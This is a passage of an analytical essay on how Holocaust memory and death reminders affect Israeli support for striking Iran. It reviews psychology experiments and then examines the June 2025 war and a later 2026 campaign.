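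Several of these experiments concern an Israeli attack on Iran. Holocaust reminders sometimes raised support for force, but the effect depended a good deal on what participants read or thought about next.

### Thinking about one's own death

The earliest of these experiments tested terror management theory, so they used reminders of death rather than of the Holocaust. The theory holds that people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to beliefs that make life seem meaningful and lasting, such as a religion or loyalty to a nation. It predicts that thinking about death makes people defend those beliefs harder, sometimes by supporting violence against whoever threatens them. Experimenters usually ask participants to write about what will happen to them when they die and how the thought makes them feel. They then give participants a distraction, such as a word puzzle, because the theory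 predicts that the effect appears only after people stop consciously thinking about death.

Hirschberger, Pyszczynski and Ein-Dor (2009), in *Vulnerability and Vigilance*, applied this method to Israelis in three studies. In one, participants thought about death and then read either conciliatory statements by Iranian leaders or hostile ones calling for Israel's destruction. The reminder of death raised support for a strike on Iran only among those who read the hostile statements. In another, all participants read about tensions with Iran, and some then reflected on how the conflict might affect them personally. The reminder raised support for violence only among those who had not done so.

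The remaining study, in which the enemy was Hezbollah, compared Israelis who had lived through war with those who had not. Among those who had, the reminder raised support for violence only when Hezbollah's statements were hostile. Among those who had not, the reminder's effect did not depend on whether the statements were hostile.

An enemy's threats are evidence about p, the chance of catastrophe, and the personal consequences of a conflict are part of C, the cost of a strike. Most participants in these studies responded to at least one of these factors after thinking about death, so the reminder did not simply stop them from reasoning. But the results also suggest that a speaker could use the reminder to build support by quoting the enemy's threats and saying little about retaliation, since these match the two conditions in which support rose.

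### Justice and usefulness

In a later article, *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, the same three psychologists examined what a death reminder changes (Hirschberger, Pyszczynski and Ein-Dor, 2015). They had 209 Israeli students write about either death or severe pain. The students then read about a missile attack from Gaza on the town of Sderot that killed many people in one version and nobody in the other. Finally, they rated statements that attacking Gaza would be just and statements that it would work.

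After the deadly attack, the death reminder raised agreement that striking back would be just. The two groups' averages differed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67; by convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one). When the missiles had killed nobody, the reminder had no detectable effect (d = −0.07). It did not make students more confident in either version that attacking Gaza would work. The evidence is a little weaker than reported, because the article gives a p-value of 0.003 for the central result, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.03.

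The article's second study is the most relevant to Israeli decisions about Iran. In it, 112 students (87 of them women, median age 23) rated eleven statements, such as "The IDF should strike Iran's nuclear facilities", on a seven-point scale. The death reminder made no significant difference to their support for an attack (d = 0.16, p = 0.39), and the observed difference was towards less support. With so few participants, the result is compatible with anything from a moderate fall in support to a small rise.

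Hirschberger and colleagues nonetheless report an indirect effect. Students who had thought about death scored somewhat higher on a questionnaire about seeking justice (d = 0.38), and students with higher scores were more supportive of attacking Iran. Multiplying the two relationships gives an increase in support of about 0.13 points on the seven-point scale. Apart from this path, the reminder was associated with a statistically non-significant fall of 0.34 points, so overall it did not increase support for an attack. The researchers attribute this to ambivalence towards a formidable enemy that could hit back. That is plausible, but the link between justice scores and support for an attack is only a correlation. People who agree with one of the questionnaire's items, "When somebody hurts you, you want to get back at them", may be readier to use force for many reasons.

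According to the article, when people feel existentially threatened, the decision to use violence "often disregards the utility of violence". This fits the responses of the students who read about the deaths in Sderot, but not those of the students who were asked about Iran. A desire for revenge may explain the difference, because a missile attack that kills civilians gives people something to avenge, while a preventive strike comes before any attack has taken place. Comparing Iran with Nazi Germany could give people a past crime to avenge, because it presents Iran as the old enemy returning.

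The article summarises related experiments that show how easily the effect can change direction. Among Palestinian citizens of Israel, a death reminder raised support for violence against Israel when they thought about the justice of the Palestinian cause, but lowered it when they thought about the advantages and disadvantages of escalation. But South Koreans and Israeli Jews who had read about violent attacks on their own people became more supportive of retaliation after the reminder, even when military experts told them that it would achieve nothing.

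### A nuclear strike in a national sample

In *An Illusional Nuclear Taboo*, Horschig (2021) surveyed 1,022 Jewish and Arab Israeli adults. About a third wrote about their own death, another third wrote about food and eating, and the rest received a reminder of Covid-19. All respondents then read an invented newspaper article reporting that Iran could now hit Israel with a nuclear weapon. Israel's response was a conventional strike in one version and a nuclear strike in the other, and Horschig asked respondents how much they would approve if Israel went ahead.

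About 54 per cent approved of the nuclear strike. The death reminder raised the odds of greater approval by a factor of 1.7. Horschig describes this as making people 1.7 times more likely to support the strike, which overstates the effect. If half of the people who wrote about food approved, an odds ratio of 1.7 implies that about 63 per cent of those who wrote about death would. The estimate is based on 265 people who correctly answered two questions checking that they had read carefully, and the standard error gives a plausible range for the odds ratio of about 1.1 to 2.6.

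The reminder did not explain support for the conventional strike, which 74 per cent approved of. Horschig argues that Israelis are already so willing to use conventional force against a threat that they need no reminder. Israel has used only conventional weapons against nuclear programmes, so this result is more relevant to its past decisions than the one about nuclear weapons. The invented article also described an Iran that already had the bomb, whereas Begin, Olmert and Netanyahu were considering attacks on countries that did not.

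Horschig also asked respondents whether they would approve of the nuclear strike if Iran was likely to retaliate. The death reminder raised the odds of approval by the same factor of 1.7, although in the 2009 experiments thinking about the consequences had removed the reminder's effect. She suggests that the results differ because an Iran already armed with a nuclear weapon could hit Israel whether or not Israel attacked.

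American participation affects Israeli support for an attack more than death reminders do. In a 2011 poll that Horschig cites, 65 per cent of Israeli Jews supported an attack on Iran coordinated with the United States, and only 31 per cent supported attacking alone, a difference of 34 percentage points. The death reminder in the example above raised support by about 13 points. Netanyahu and Barak could not have made up for the absence of American participation by making the public think about death, even if the reminder raised support for conventional strikes as much as it did for nuclear ones.

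### Is the death-reminder effect real?

A large replication project, Many Labs 4, failed to reproduce the death-reminder effect, and defenders of terror management theory have disputed what that failure shows. Horschig also mentions older doubts, including doubt that evolution would have produced a special defence against the thought of death. She has some confidence in the theory because hundreds of studies have used it.

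The studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests because their samples were small. According to a review that Horschig cites, 277 experiments carried out before 2010 had an average of 87 participants. An experiment that divides 87 people into two groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size (d) is about 0.6 or more. Smaller effects will usually be missed, and those that do reach significance will tend to look larger than they are. If journals also prefer positive results, they can publish hundreds of experiments that appear to support an effect that is very weak or does not exist.

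The Israeli studies are also not fully independent. Gilad Hirschberger co-wrote the 2009 and 2015 articles and most of the experimental studies on Holocaust reminders, and he sat on the committee that examined Horschig's thesis. Such overlap is normal in a small field and no reason to suspect anyone, but agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than agreement between rival laboratories would be.

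Even if the death-reminder effect is not real, reminders of the Holocaust could still affect support for a strike. Unlike thoughts of one's own death, which contain no information about Iran, they suggest that some enemies mean what they say and that other countries may not help. People can change their minds about a strike for those reasons, without any unconscious fear.

### Reminders of the Holocaust

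Canetti, Hirschberger and colleagues (2018), in *Collective Trauma From the Lab to the Real World*, tested the effects of Holocaust reminders on Israeli Jews in experiments with 57 and 61 participants. The reminders raised support for aggressive policies against a current enemy and lowered support for compromise by strengthening participants' identification with Zionist ideology. They had this effect only when they framed the Holocaust as a crime against the Jews in particular (an "exclusive" framing), rather than as a crime against humanity (an "inclusive" framing).

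These samples were even smaller than usual. An experiment with 57 people in two groups can reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, which would be surprisingly large for a brief reminder of something Israelis already know well. Canetti and colleagues found a similar pattern among 152 people around Holocaust Remembrance Day, when the reminders come from sirens, ceremonies and speeches. This makes the finding more believable and suggests that Israelis were unusually receptive on the days when Netanyahu spoke about Iran at Yad Vashem.

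*When criticism is ineffective* (Hirschberger, Lifshin and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that resembles the dispute of 2012. The researchers reminded 116 Israelis of the Holocaust and then had them read either that President Obama supported Israel's right to attack Iran or that he opposed an attack. Horschig reports that the Holocaust reminder significantly increased support for attacking. As the title suggests, the researchers doubt that an ally's criticism restrains people who have a historical trauma in mind. In 2012, however, American opposition was among the strongest arguments against a strike, and Israeli officials and former security chiefs repeated it. Those officials knew what Israel received from the United States, whereas the participants had only read about Obama's opinion.

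Reminders of past suffering can also reduce people's guilt about the harm their own side does. In 2008 the psychologists Michael Wohl and Nyla Branscombe reported that Canadian Jews reminded of the Holocaust felt less collective guilt about Israel's treatment of the Palestinians, partly because they were more likely to blame the conflict on Palestinian terrorism. A reminder of the Cambodian genocide did not reduce guilt as much, and non-Jews did not respond to the Holocaust reminder in this way. Wohl and Branscombe found a similar effect among Americans, who felt less guilt about the harm their country had done in Iraq after being reminded of Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001.

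Guilt is not the same as support for force, but it could affect the strike threshold through C. A cabinet that feels less guilty about foreign casualties may give them less weight, which would lower C even if the strike itself were unchanged. Begin's government in 1981 and Olmert's in 2007 did not ignore such casualties entirely. Both cited the danger that bombing a running reactor would pose to Iraqi or Syrian civilians, but they used it as a reason to attack sooner.

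### Four lessons that conflict

Klar, Schori-Eyal and Klar (2013), in *The "never again" State of Israel*, identify four lessons that Israelis draw from the Holocaust and call them incongruent voices. Jews must never again be passive victims and never forsake other Jews, but they must also never be bystanders when others suffer and never become perpetrators.

Begin and Netanyahu applied the command never to be a passive victim to nuclear programmes. The duty not to forsake other Jews can also support striking those programmes, though it can equally mean rescuing Jewish communities abroad. The ban on standing by while other peoples suffer could justify either taking in refugees or using force to protect them. The ban on becoming a perpetrator counts against a war that would kill many civilians. A reminder of the Holocaust can therefore bring to mind opposite instructions, much as Lustick's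 "template" and "object lesson" lead to opposite policies.

*The Shadows of the Past* (2017) treats two of these attitudes as traits that vary in strength from person to person. One is a sense of perpetual victimhood, the belief that different enemies keep persecuting one's group, and the other is a fear of becoming the victimiser. In a study of the Northern Ireland conflict, people with a stronger sense of victimhood were less willing to forgive, while those who feared becoming victimisers were more willing. In an experiment on memory, people who feared becoming victimisers remembered harm more accurately, whoever had suffered it. People with a strong sense of victimhood remembered it less accurately, but only when the victims were Palestinians.

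Fear that one's group will die out can also lead people to strengthen the group without going to war. In 2010 Wohl, Branscombe and Stephen Reysen reported four studies of "collective angst", their term for worry about the group's future. Jews who thought about the Holocaust, or whom the researchers reminded of it, became more eager to strengthen their own group. French Canadians who felt threatened by English Canada reacted in the same way. Ben-Gurion responded similarly to his fear of annihilation, seeking immigrants, allies and a nuclear deterrent before he considered destroying anyone else's weapons.

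*Extinction Threat and Reciprocal Threat Reduction* tested how Israelis responded when Israel seemed more or less able to cope with a nuclear-capable Iran. When they believed that the danger was greater, they became less willing to compromise with Hamas but more willing to compromise with the Palestinian Authority. Fear of one enemy gives people more reason to settle with another if they think it will keep its word. Yitzhak Rabin seems to have understood this in the 1990s, when he used the danger from Iran to justify negotiating with the Palestine Liberation Organization.

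### Family history and the war after October 2023

If the memory of the Holocaust itself makes people favour force, its effects should be strongest in survivors' families, but the evidence is mixed. In a nationally representative survey of 867 people, Canetti and colleagues found that survivors and their descendants reacted to political violence with a stronger sense of existential threat, which was associated with more militant views. *Transmitting the sum of all fears*, a study of 106 people, reports that survivors' children were more preoccupied with the Iranian nuclear threat than other Israelis were.

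However, in a larger study, *The Holocaust, the Socialization of Victimhood and Outgroup Political Attitudes in Israel* (2025), Wayne, Damann and Fachter found that a family's suffering in the Holocaust had surprisingly little influence on present attitudes to other groups. They surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 Jewish Israelis, half of them direct descendants of survivors, and analysed 98 state-approved school textbooks.

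These findings may be compatible, because a person can worry more about Iran than his neighbour does without being more hostile to other groups or more willing to bomb them. Another possibility is that schools and public ceremonies have spread the memory so widely that families now make little difference. In that case the Holocaust could still influence everyone's attitudes, but comparing families would not reveal it. The disagreement between Begin and Shimon Peres about Osirak is consistent with a weak role for family history, since both had lost close relatives to the Germans.

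*Widespread Religious and Spiritual Change Due to War* used terror management theory to study whether 1,278 Jewish-Israeli students had become more or less religious during the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The hypothesis was that changes would occur in both directions, depending on what was normal in each student's surroundings. The study did not need to add a reminder of death, since the war already was one. For the same reason, a wartime experiment on Israelis' support for preventive strikes has no control group free of thoughts of death, so a reminder may appear to have no effect.

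### From volunteers to ministers

Cabinet ministers differ in important ways from the participants in these studies. The students who answered questions about Iran in 2015 were mostly women in their early twenties, and their answers had no consequences. Israeli security cabinets have consisted largely of older men, several of them former generals. The 2009 finding about people with direct experience of war is more relevant to ministers, because those participants supported more violence only when they had a reason in the enemy's words. One experiment about Hezbollah cannot show how generals think, but the result is consistent with the caution of Ehud Barak in 2007 and Benny Gantz in 2011.

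An experiment measures opinion minutes after a reminder, whereas Begin's cabinet approved the attack on Osirak more than seven months before it took place. In that time ministers also hear about aircraft, casualties and allies. The Palestinian citizens of Israel who thought about costs and benefits became less willing to support violence. If ministers respond the same way, a prime minister who opens the discussion by invoking Auschwitz and then asks for a vote should get more support for a strike than one who speaks after the chief of staff has estimated the losses.

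Even a modest effect could decide a close vote. Suppose eight ministers decide independently, each is equally likely to vote for or against a strike, and approval requires five votes. The chance of approval is then 36 per cent. If a reminder raised each minister's chance of voting yes to 63 per cent, as in the earlier example, the chance of approval would rise to 66 per cent. If each minister had only a 20 per cent chance of voting yes at first, the same change in the odds would raise the chance of approval from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. Real ministers influence one another, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why an effect visible in a survey might have mattered in a divided cabinet and made almost no difference in a sceptical one.

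This research studies the people who hear a leader invoke the Holocaust, so it mainly tests whether existential claims win support for decisions made on other grounds. It cannot show whether the leader is sincere. A more direct test of how the comparison affects decision-makers would give retired ministers and generals the same intelligence file on an enemy's programme, with the Holocaust comparison in only half of the copies, and ask them to vote on a strike. Their questions before the vote would be as informative as the votes, because they would show whether the comparison made anyone less interested in whether the strike would work.

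The results apply more directly to the public, which can influence a cabinet from outside. Horschig argues in *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* that leaders can inflate a threat to exploit people's existential fear, and that public support can embolden them to act more aggressively. Something like this happened in 1967, when public fear forced Levi Eshkol to give the defence ministry to Moshe Dayan. It could not have happened in 1981 or 2007, because the public did not know an attack was coming.

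## The June 2025 war against Iran

Israel went to war with Iran on 13 June 2025, bombing the main enrichment plant at Natanz and killing Iran's three top security chiefs in the opening hours. American bombers struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire took effect two days later. Netanyahu had compared Iran to Nazi Germany since 2006, but his security chiefs and several ministers had resisted an attack when he pressed for one between 2010 and 2012. He made much the same case in 2025, in very different circumstances.

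### What had changed since 2012

President Donald Trump withdrew in 2018 from the nuclear agreement that Netanyahu had opposed in 2015, and Iran then sharply increased its stock of enriched uranium. The Express Tribune's *Report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* cites an International Atomic Energy Agency estimate that Iran had 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent by 17 May 2025, nearly 50 per cent more than in February. A bomb normally needs uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, but Iran was the only country without nuclear weapons that was enriching to 60 per cent.

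Iran had meanwhile lost much of its protection. In 2012 Israel had expected Hezbollah to retaliate for any strike on Iran. In 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and battered the militia until it accepted a ceasefire in November. Iran fired missiles directly at Israel in April and October that year, and Israel's second reply, on 26 October, crippled the air defences around Iran's nuclear sites. According to The Jerusalem Post (2025), which spoke to many of the people involved, Israel then knew for the first time that it could destroy those sites "nearly at will".

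If the events of 2024 cut the harm to Israel in the 2012 illustration from 10 to 4 and raised the reduction in risk from 30% to 40%, the strike threshold would fall from 33% to 10%, even if no one described Iran in more alarming terms.

### Holocaust analogies after 7 October

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel and killed 1,200 people, most of them civilians. Three days later Netanyahu told President Joe Biden that Israel had not seen such savagery since the Holocaust. The following January he held up an Arabic copy of *Mein Kampf* and promised that the army would prevent "the next massacre". *The Post-October 7 Specter of the Holocaust* (Wermenbol, 2025) places these remarks in a long political tradition. In the 1990s, for instance, Netanyahu had compared Yitzhak Rabin's accords with the Palestinians to the appeasement of Hitler.

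Scholars of genocide and antisemitism disagreed publicly about the comparison. Some saw a real connection between Nazi antisemitism and that of Hamas. Others wrote in a November 2023 open letter that appealing to Holocaust memory "dangerously misrepresents the causes of violence in Israel-Palestine". Wermenbol, who is closer to the critics, thinks that people who stress a shared antisemitism often neglect the different conditions in which it grows. She also thinks Israel has used Holocaust memory to justify its offensive in Gaza and to deflect criticism of what it did to Palestinian civilians.

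That argument was about Gaza, but the attack also changed how Israelis could reason about Iran. Hamas had said for years that it wanted to destroy Israel, then massacred the people it could reach, and Israeli intelligence failed to see it coming. An Israeli official later told Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet, in *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, that Iran might likewise start building a weapon with "no way for us to notice".

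This worry matters much more when the possible loss is large. The earlier example of waiting assumed that the government would learn in time whether a programme was heading for catastrophe. Suppose the figures are the same, but the government learns in time only with probability q. If the loss is 10, waiting is worth 1.2q and striking now is worth 0.5, so waiting is better when q is above about 42%. If the loss is 1,000, q has to be above 99.5%. No intelligence service could guarantee that, and Israel's certainly could not after 7 October. The Hamas attack therefore strengthened the case for striking Iran, even though nothing had changed in Iran.

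The evidence is mixed on how well Israel could judge Iran's nuclear progress. Israel had recruited agents who worked inside the plants at Natanz and Fordow, and The Jerusalem Post concluded from the success of the June attacks that Israel had a clear view of that progress. But agents at known sites may not notice work at an unknown one. Iran had removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment, and the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that inspectors had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

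### From Yad Vashem to a "nuclear Holocaust"

Netanyahu spoke at Yad Vashem on 23 April 2025, the eve of Holocaust Remembrance Day. He said that Israel would stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons and would fight fanatical regimes forcefully and "on time", which he called "the main lesson learned from the Holocaust". He also said that Hamas was exactly like the Nazis. President Isaac Herzog, who spoke earlier in the ceremony, was more careful. He heard echoes of the Holocaust in the testimonies from 7 October but said that nothing compared with the scale of the Holocaust (Stub 2025, *Herzog at Yad Vashem*).

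American and Iranian negotiators were holding indirect talks when Netanyahu spoke. The New York Times had reported the week before that Trump had dissuaded Israel from attacking in the short term (AFP's *Netanyahu slams Iran, Hamas as Israel commemorates the Holocaust*, 2025). On 13 June Netanyahu disclosed that he had originally planned the attack for late April (Ynet's *Netanyahu*). He had therefore spoken of the duty to act on time in the same weeks he had planned to attack. Neither Stub nor AFP reports him giving a date for an Iranian bomb, so the urgency seems to have come from Holocaust memory alone.

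On 13 June, Netanyahu (2025) said in *Operation Rising Lion* that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn it into weapons, and could have a bomb within a year or even a few months. He said Israel refused to be the victim of a "nuclear Holocaust". He recalled the leaders of the 1930s who "failed to act in time" and declared that "never again is now".

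He also said that a leader's hardest decision was to thwart a danger before it had fully materialised, which is a fair definition of preventive force. Yet he justified it with a maxim about pre-emption, that when someone comes to kill you, you should rise and act first. He attributed the maxim to the Bible, but it comes from a discussion in the Talmud of a burglar who is already breaking into a house and whom the owner can presume ready to kill.

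Netanyahu addressed part of the speech to Americans, comparing Israel to New Jersey in size, thanking Trump, and warning that Iranian missiles would eventually reach the United States. He was starker with Israelis that day, saying that if Iran had nuclear weapons "we simply won't be here" (Ynet's *Netanyahu reveals*). He was treating possession of a bomb as equivalent to its use, without addressing the argument over deterrence.

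Israel had also come to describe Iran's conventional missiles as an existential threat. Netanyahu said that Iran was preparing to make tens of thousands of them within three years. After the October raid, however, Israel had claimed that it had cut Iran's production from 14 missiles a week to one, and that recovery would take one to two years. Making even 10,000 in three years would require about 64 a week, more than four times the rate before the raid. Iran may have been planning new factories, as Israel said, but The Jerusalem Post found the shift between the two claims jarring. On 24 June, in *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion* (2025), Netanyahu listed the missiles as one of two threats of annihilation that he said the war had removed.

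### Capability, intention and imminence

Netanyahu's claim about the uranium was sound. If 408.6 kilograms was enough for nine bombs, Iran's stockpile had been growing by enough for about three more every three months. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had said in April that Iran had the pieces of a puzzle and could one day put them together (Just Security's *Why War?*). Iran would still have had to enrich the uranium further, build a working device and fit it to a missile.

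The evidence about Iran's intentions was mixed. The IAEA's governing board had asked for a full account of Iran's undeclared nuclear material, and Grossi responded in a second report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). According to Fortune (2025), the agency concluded that Iran had run "an undeclared structured nuclear program" until the early 2000s. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) identifies this as Iran's crash weapons programme and adds that nobody knew where some of the leftover material or equipment had gone. These findings show that Iran once wanted a bomb and hid the evidence, but not what it wanted in 2025. Grossi said the agency had not concluded that Iran was building a bomb.

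In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, had told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Ayatollah Khamenei had not authorised one. She added that officials in Tehran were discussing nuclear weapons more openly (Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025)). A person whom Israeli officials had briefed told Shih and colleagues that Israeli intelligence also believed Khamenei had given no order to build one.

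Israeli and American officials differed over how to interpret the work of some Iranian scientists. Israeli officials believed that the scientists had resumed studying plastic explosives, neutron radiation and a multi-point detonation device, which can set off a nuclear explosion. The Americans had seen similar intelligence in 2024 and concluded that the research could shorten the route to a crude bomb if Khamenei chose to build one. Jacob Nagel, a longtime adviser to Netanyahu, admitted that there was never a "smoking gun", but said that the research was hard to explain as civilian and that the scientists had continued it after the Biden administration asked Iran about it.

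Ariel Levite, a former Israeli arms control official, called the disagreement "hairsplitting", because a country can get so close to a bomb that the final order to build one hardly matters. His view of the danger was reasonable, but the order matters a good deal in choosing how to respond, because a government that has not yet decided to build a bomb may still accept a deal.

Israel's weakest claim was that the threat was imminent. Lillis and Cohen report in *Israel says Iran was racing toward a nuclear weapon* that American intelligence thought Iran was up to three years from being able to deliver a weapon to a target. Netanyahu's estimate of a few months or a year seems to refer to making a device, so the two estimates may be closer than they look. But both start from a decision to build a weapon, which neither American nor Israeli analysts believed Khamenei had made.

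Israel did have real deadlines, but they concerned its opportunity to strike. Officials expected Iran to have rebuilt its air defences by the second half of 2025, and Iran was digging a deeper site at Natanz. The power to reimpose international sanctions under the 2015 agreement would expire in October. The Jerusalem Post called the public claim that Iran had almost reached a point of no return "at least partially spin". Its sources had said not long before that Iran was still not very close to that point. The person who had been in touch with Israeli officials did not think the analysts had distorted their findings, but did believe in "Netanyahu taking the inch and running a mile with it".

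### A unanimous vote

Israel's security cabinet unanimously approved the attack on the night of 12 June. To mislead Iran, the government had announced the meeting as a discussion of the hostages in Gaza, and every minister signed a secrecy agreement. The Jerusalem Post reported that only a handful of officials knew the full plan. But a senior official told Ynet that ministers had received specific briefings in the preceding days (*Senior Israeli official*), and Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, recalled presenting the final plan to them before a show of hands (Israel National News). By the time of the vote, the armed forces had been preparing the operation for months and were ready to launch it within hours.

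The main argument came earlier, over how to respond to Iran's missile attacks. In April 2024 Benny Gantz and Gadi Eisenkot, two former chiefs of staff in the war cabinet, urged restraint because they feared a regional war. David Barnea, the director of the Mossad, wanted close coordination with Washington. Yoav Gallant, the defence minister, and Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, wanted to hit harder. By October Gallant and Halevi also preferred not to strike the nuclear sites, to keep Biden's support. None of them is reported to have argued that a nuclear Iran would be harmless.

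Most of these men had left their posts by June 2025. Gantz and Eisenkot left the government in June 2024, Netanyahu dismissed Gallant that November, and Zamir replaced Halevi. The new defence minister, Israel Katz, was a party loyalist without senior military experience. The Jerusalem Post considers the largest change since October 2024 to be the loss of moderating voices, along with a feeling that Trump had betrayed Israel. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran desk in military intelligence research, also says that security chiefs once forced Netanyahu to back down, but that almost nothing checks him now (New Lines Magazine's *Could Netanyahu’s Iran Obsession Be His Undoing?*).

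The departures may have mattered less than this suggests, because Gantz supported the attack once it began, and his earlier worries about escalation concerned a stronger Iran with a stronger Hezbollah beside it. But politicians find it much easier to back a war that has started than to vote to start one, so his support in June does not show how he would have voted.

### The first days

Yair Lapid, the opposition leader, had called for an election to remove Netanyahu only days before the attack. He now said that the government still needed to fall, "but not in the midst of an existential fight" (PBS's *Israel's opposition leader rallies behind Iran operation after months of criticizing Netanyahu*). Lapid gave the existential fight as his reason for suspending ordinary politics, much as Buzan and his colleagues would expect. But Iranian missiles were also landing on Israeli cities, and one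 had damaged the home of Lapid's son, so politicians would probably have set aside their disputes however the war was described.

According to The Week's *Israel-Iran conflict* (2025), Lapid based his own case for the war mainly on Iran's support for Hamas and Hezbollah and on past attacks abroad. By 18 June he was urging the United States to join. Gantz praised the government for its decision, and even Yair Golan, the left-wing leader who had recently accused Israeli soldiers of killing babies as a hobby, backed the war (JNS's *Israeli opposition leaders rally behind military campaign against Iran*). After the American strikes, Golan called for an agreement.

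JNS's *Netanyahu meets Lapid for security briefing amid Iran war* (2025) describes the "Zionist opposition parties" as unanimous, but that term excludes the parties most Arab citizens vote for. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Flash Survey* (2025), 82 per cent of Jewish respondents supported the attack and 65 per cent of Arab respondents opposed it. Two-thirds of the Arab respondents, who faced the same missiles, thought Netanyahu's motives were mainly political.

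The press was less uniform than the party leaders. On the first day, Israel Hayom (2025) added its own headings to Netanyahu's address, one of which stated as fact that Iran's enrichment programme "poses immediate danger". Within days, Ynet's *US intel challenges Israeli position on Iran* reported that American analysts contradicted the prime minister, and The Jerusalem Post described his deadline as partly spin. These were the right doubts to raise, but the newspapers raised them only after the bombing had begun. Al Majalla's *Fact or fear?*, which applies securitization theory to the war, argues that Israeli leaders can easily suppress or ignore anyone who speaks out against war, but it names nobody they silenced in June.

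Citrinowicz made the fullest case against the war. He thought Israel should have given diplomacy a chance, and complained that after the bombing it no longer knew where the enriched uranium or the centrifuges were. His complaint is a good answer to the official who feared missing an Iranian rush to build a bomb, because an attack meant to relieve that fear could leave Israel knowing less than it would have under an agreement that included inspections.

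Israelis supported the attack on Iran more than the war in Gaza, although Netanyahu had compared both enemies to the Nazis. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Domestic Response to Operation “Rising Lion”* (2025) analyses polls by the Institute for National Security Studies, in which 73 per cent of Israelis supported the attack on Iran and only 18 per cent thought the decision mainly political. When Israel resumed the war in Gaza that spring, 54 per cent had called the motive political, and by mid-June 60.5 per cent wanted that war to end. Israelis seem to have judged each war partly by its prospects, since nearly half of them expected the attack on Iran to remove most of the nuclear threat.

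Jewish Israelis had also stopped insisting on American participation. About two-thirds of Jewish respondents told the Israel Democracy Institute that it was right to attack without a promise of American help. In 2011, only 31 per cent had supported attacking alone. Both surveys from June 2025 began two days into the war, when the public was rallying behind the army, so they cannot show how many Israelis would have approved beforehand. Trust in the government soon fell back to its earlier level.

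### Opportunity and American consent

Netanyahu says that in November 2024 he ordered the destruction of Iran's nuclear programme. That month, military intelligence and the air force held a ten-hour conference on how to do it (The Jerusalem Post). By March 2025, according to Shih and colleagues, senior officials had decided to strike by June, with or without the United States. They conclude that Israel acted more because it had a rare chance to damage a weakened enemy than because of any imminent threat or new intelligence that Iran was rushing to build a bomb.

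Iran's weakness strengthened the case for an attack. It made the attack safer, and it made the threat look worse because Israel predicted that Iran would speed up its nuclear work after losing Nasrallah (Naharnet's *Netanyahu says decision to attack Iran was taken after Nasrallah was killed*). The prediction was reasonable. Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator, also found it unsurprising that a country with failing allies would move back towards building a bomb. But if Iran is dangerous when strong because it can carry out its threats, and also when weak because it is desperate, no change in its strength can count against attacking it.

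American consent mattered too. In October 2024 Biden said he would not support strikes on nuclear sites, and Israel avoided them even though some senior Israeli officials wanted to attack (Davenport 2024, *Under U.S. Pressure, Israel Avoids Iran Nuclear Targets*). Netanyahu still wanted American help against Iranian missiles. On 7 April 2025 Trump told him the United States would negotiate with Iran. The planned attack was moved from April to June, though Netanyahu attributed the delay to operational reasons.

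It is less clear what Trump agreed to in June. The Jerusalem Post reports that he asked Netanyahu to wait some months and that Netanyahu refused. Israeli officials said at the time that they had coordinated the attack with Washington and that the apparent quarrel was a deception. Trump probably preferred more talks but did not forbid the attack. That was enough for Netanyahu, because Israel's air defences had already coped with two Iranian barrages and he was more confident that Israel could manage without American help.

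Military opportunity and American tolerance explain the timing of the attack far better than Holocaust memory does. Netanyahu could have warned of a nuclear holocaust just as easily in October 2024, when he held back. According to The Jerusalem Post, he was among the Israeli leaders most hesitant to use force in October 2023 and became the boldest after a series of military successes.

Iran's weakness gave Netanyahu an opportunity to attack, but it does not explain why he took it. Weakness also made Iran easier to bargain with, and Trump first used it to negotiate. Israeli officials feared that Trump would settle for an agreement like the one of 2015, leaving Iran able to build a bomb later. That objection does not depend on any historical analogy, but a leader who sees the present as another 1938 will consider a poor agreement worse than none. The Jerusalem Post observed that even a mediocre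 agreement could have reduced the immediate danger and given Israel time, and that no Israeli official would say so publicly.

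## The 2026 war and the dispute over another campaign

Israel and the United States attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026, eight months after Netanyahu had said that the June war removed two threats of annihilation. The new campaign, which Israel called Operation Roaring Lion, killed Ayatollah Khamenei, but the regime survived and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. By November Netanyahu was lobbying for a third attack.

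### From the uranium to the regime

In Ynet's *תוכנית החורבן* ("The Plan of Ruin"), the journalist Ronen Bergman (2026) reports a frank account of why Israel went back to war from a senior security official who helped plan both campaigns, whom he calls Adam. According to Adam, Israel had neither destroyed nor removed Iran's enriched uranium in June 2025, so the threat remained. Israel had also misjudged, again, how quickly Iran would rebuild its missile programme. Adam says the government therefore chose a much broader plan to overthrow the regime and install a friendly replacement, which would solve every problem at once if it worked.

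*Kurds, Ahmadinejad and a march on Tehran* (Eyal, 2026) traces the idea to the political leaders, who had come to believe that neither the nuclear crisis nor the wider conflict would end while the regime survived. They imposed this view on the army and the intelligence services. They saw Donald Trump's presidency as an opportunity that might not last, and Netanyahu told Trump that inaction would do more harm than action, even at the risk of failure.

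The cabinet never officially published its aim of "creating the conditions for regime change". Eyal's Hebrew original describes the wording as a compromise between people who disagreed deeply about the purpose of the war. On the eve of the attack, the Mossad told ministers that regime change would come within one to three years. One minister told Eyal that they had understood it would happen much faster, with Israel killing Khamenei, Kurdish forces invading, protesters filling the streets, and Mahmoud Ahmadinejad taking over as Israel's agent.

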